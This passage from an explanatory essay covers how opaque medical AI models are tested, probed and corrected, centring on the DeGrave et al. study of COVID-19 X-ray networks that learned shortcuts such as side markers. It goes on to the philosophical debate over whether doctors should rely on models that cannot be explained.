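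Testing is still possible. If a network makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen X-rays, its users can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 0.1 per cent. A network with an error rate of 0.1 per cent would get a perfect result only about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The estimate applies only to X-rays from the same source as those tested.

Researchers can also probe a layer for a chosen property by training a weighted sum to detect it, as the Google DeepMind team did for harmful requests. If they can detect a patient's sex this way, the layer contains that information, but the network may not use it. Researchers can only probe for properties they have thought of.

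Because conditions change, hospitals also need to monitor a model in use. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, cite a network for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training. In a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many photographs because the lighting was poor. Staff can detect this problem by counting rejected images. Wrong labels are harder to detect because someone has to compare them with later diagnoses.

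### Finding a fault before use

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what they relied on. (A journal published the study in 2021.)

They were suspicious because the earlier groups had taken X-rays of people with COVID-19 from one source and of people without it from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the letters marking the left and right sides of the body, would therefore perfectly separate patients with COVID-19 from those without it. In an account from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" and says it lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead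 of disease.

DeGrave and colleagues assembled two collections of X-rays. The first resembled those in the earlier work, with 112,120 negative X-rays from one American hospital and 408 positive ones from scientific papers and websites. The second was meant to be closer to ideal, with 96,270 negative X-rays from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, and 1,596 positive ones from hospitals in the same region. They trained networks on each collection and tested them on new images from both.

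The networks had AUCs above 0.99 on images from the collection used in training, but DeGrave and colleagues report AUCs of only 0.70 and 0.76 on the other collection. The networks therefore lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The problem occurred even with the Spanish collection, whose images came from more similar sources.

The drop remained after DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They did this because the Spanish positives might have been harder to recognise. Many of the positive X-rays in the first collection came from scientific papers, which tend to show clear cases, while the Spanish positives were identified by laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs looked normal.

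They then looked for the cues. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the side markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Next, they trained other networks to redraw negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, and vice versa. These networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, as a radiologist would expect, but they also changed the side markers and the borders of the image.

Finally, DeGrave and colleagues altered images by hand. In one negative X-ray, they replaced the side marker with one from a positive X-ray. This raised the network's output from −13.86 to −0.01 in log-odds, or from about a one-in-a-million chance of COVID-19 to almost 50 per cent. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size generally had much smaller effects. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners also raised the output sharply. These results come from single images,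 but they confirm that the networks responded to the cues in the heat maps. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the group audited hundreds of models, because chance variations in training can produce different models.

The heat maps were useful here because the researchers treated them as leads and tested them. The cues also turned out to have ordinary names, so the researchers could find a serious fault without a complete set of rules. But the same methods could easily miss a cue that is invisible or spread thinly across the image.

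Testing at other hospitals can miss faults too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex in both collections. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both collections, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still do well on the outside test.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, an earlier study, shows how much a network could gain just by recognising where an X-ray came from. A network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. A trivial model that ranked X-rays only by how common pneumonia was in each of the two systems reached 0.861 on the same-system images. For example, suppose two hospitals each X-ray 1,000 patients, and 400 have pneumonia at the first but only 20 at the second. Ranking every patient at the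 first hospital above every patient at the second gives an AUC of about 0.79, without any information about the lungs.

If the rules are explicit, a program can list every rule that uses a hospital's name or another suspicious input. Someone still has to recognise that a rule is faulty, as the researchers did when they read the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

### Correcting a fault

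Correcting an additive model can be as simple as redrawing one curve. In a forest, conditions about asthma may appear in hundreds of trees, and editing one changes the estimates for every patient whose record reaches it. Retraining the forest on better data is usually more practical than editing it. A program can then search the new forest to check that the unwanted pattern is gone.

The COVID-19 networks had no term to delete. Covering the side markers would have removed one cue but left another, the position of the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues also tried simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from another network, but these did no better at other hospitals. Domain adaptation, a common remedy, trains a network to ignore an image's source. It can't work when every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, because ignoring the source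 would also mean ignoring the label.

DeGrave and colleagues instead recommend collecting and processing training images the way the hospitals that will use the model do. They also suggest training networks to grade the visible signs of disease in an X-ray. Researchers have to repeat the tests after retraining, since the new network may have learned a different shortcut.

| Task | Explicit rules, but too many | No readable rules |
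|---|---|---|
| Explain one output | Trace the case and drop conditions that can't change the result | Use a post-hoc method, then alter the input to check it |
| Predict behaviour on new inputs | Search the rules by computer; prove limits for whole groups of patients | Test on similar inputs; probe layers; prove limits on raw inputs |
| Find a fault before use | Search for suspicious rules | Test at other hospitals and swap suspected cues |
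| Correct a fault | Edit a rule or retrain, then search again | Change the data and retrain, then test again and monitor |

The methods in the right-hand column also work for models with explicit rules.

### The dispute over medical use

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether doctors should use models that nobody can explain, and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

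The philosopher Alex John London is the best-known defender of the view that tested reliability can be enough. In passages that Blackman and Veerapen quote, he says that doctors often don't know how a treatment works, and that the results of careful trials are frequently more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. He also warns that patients suffer if hospitals choose less accurate tests. Durán and Jongsma take a similar position. Grote describes the reasoning as a demand for consistency: if trials are enough to justify using a drug nobody fully understands, they should be enough for a model.

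Grote objects that results for models don't carry over to new settings as well as results for drugs do. A model can fail at another hospital because the cameras, the patients or the labels are different. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can recognise this risk from information about the training data, and that a model with a plausible explanation may also fail elsewhere.

The COVID-19 study partly supports both sides. The way researchers had assembled the training data was reason enough for suspicion before anyone examined a network. But the Spanish collection, which had seemed safer, turned out to have the same problem.

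Others want hospitals to use models that are interpretable by design, like the additive pneumonia model. Cynthia Rudin has called for an end to post-hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions, and denies that readable models have to be less accurate. Babic and Cohen also prefer readable models to post-hoc explanations, but accept that the most accurate model is sometimes unreadable. They would rather people chose openly between accuracy and readability than pretended a post-hoc explanation removes the need to choose.

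Grote distinguishes a strong form of interpretability by design, which uses only simple models, from a moderate form that combines a neural network with readable parts. He doubts that the strong form is always feasible and considers the moderate form more promising. His main example is a network for mammograms that imitates how radiologists compare a new image with earlier cases. A radiologist might see which earlier mass the network treated as most similar but still not know what made the two similar.

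Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend clinicians who prefer interpretable systems even when a black box is more accurate. One argument for this preference, which Blackman and Veerapen also quote, is that accurate predictions don't automatically improve patients' health, because doctors respond differently to a program's output than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice.

Suppose an unreadable model is right about 95 patients in 100. A doctor who can't tell when to trust it overrules it for 20 patients at random, and her own judgement is right 80 per cent of the time. Together they are right about 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92 patients. If a readable model is right about 93 patients, and its reasons help her correct three of its seven mistakes without adding new ones, they are right about 96. With some other numbers, the unreadable model would give better results. A hospital can find out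 which model works better for its doctors only by testing them together.

Whether to accept an opaque model should depend partly on why it is hard to explain. For clinical records, a readable alternative often exists, and the additive model did slightly better than the forest at predicting deaths from pneumonia. A hospital should therefore try a readable model before accepting a forest. If the forest is clearly more accurate, hospital staff can at least search its rules and prove limits on its behaviour instead of relying on testing alone.

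For X-rays, a simple model that uses a radiologist's terms may be much less accurate than a network. London's argument is therefore strongest for image networks. But the COVID-19 networks show that ordinary accuracy tests of such networks can be badly misleading. A hospital that relies on testing needs results from several other hospitals, experiments with suspected cues, and continued monitoring.

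A network needs these same precautions and tests whether it is strictly unexplainable or just hasn't been explained yet. The difference matters more to people deciding whether to fund further attempts to find its rules.

### Experts who cannot say how they know

London also compares opaque models with medical practice, where many decisions rest on associations that nobody can fully explain. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance without being able to state the rule she uses. Hospitals rely on her anyway, so the lack of a stated rule can't be enough to disqualify a network. Asking for her reasons may not reveal the rule either, because people, like the language model that described carrying the 1, can sincerely describe a method they didn't use.

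But a good record means something different for a radiologist than for a network. She knows that a letter in the corner of an X-ray has nothing to do with disease, so swapping it wouldn't change her diagnosis, but we can't assume that a network would ignore the letter too. If a radiologist does have a blind spot, colleagues with different training may catch her mistakes, whereas 200 hospitals that use the same network will all repeat its mistakes.

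A doctor can also often name some of the things she considered, even if she can't state a complete rule. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic of London who makes this point about lithium, a drug for mood disorders. Doctors who prescribe it know which facts about the patient they weighed, so they can notice when the patient is unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can likewise compare a patient with the people in a network's training data. That works for age and ethnicity, which hospitals record, but not for an unrecorded difference between X-ray machines.

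In other ways, a network is easier to check than a radiologist. DeGrave and colleagues could run a network on 1,000 altered copies of one X-ray, each with a different patch moved. A radiologist would recognise the picture after a few copies, and her earlier answers would influence the later ones.
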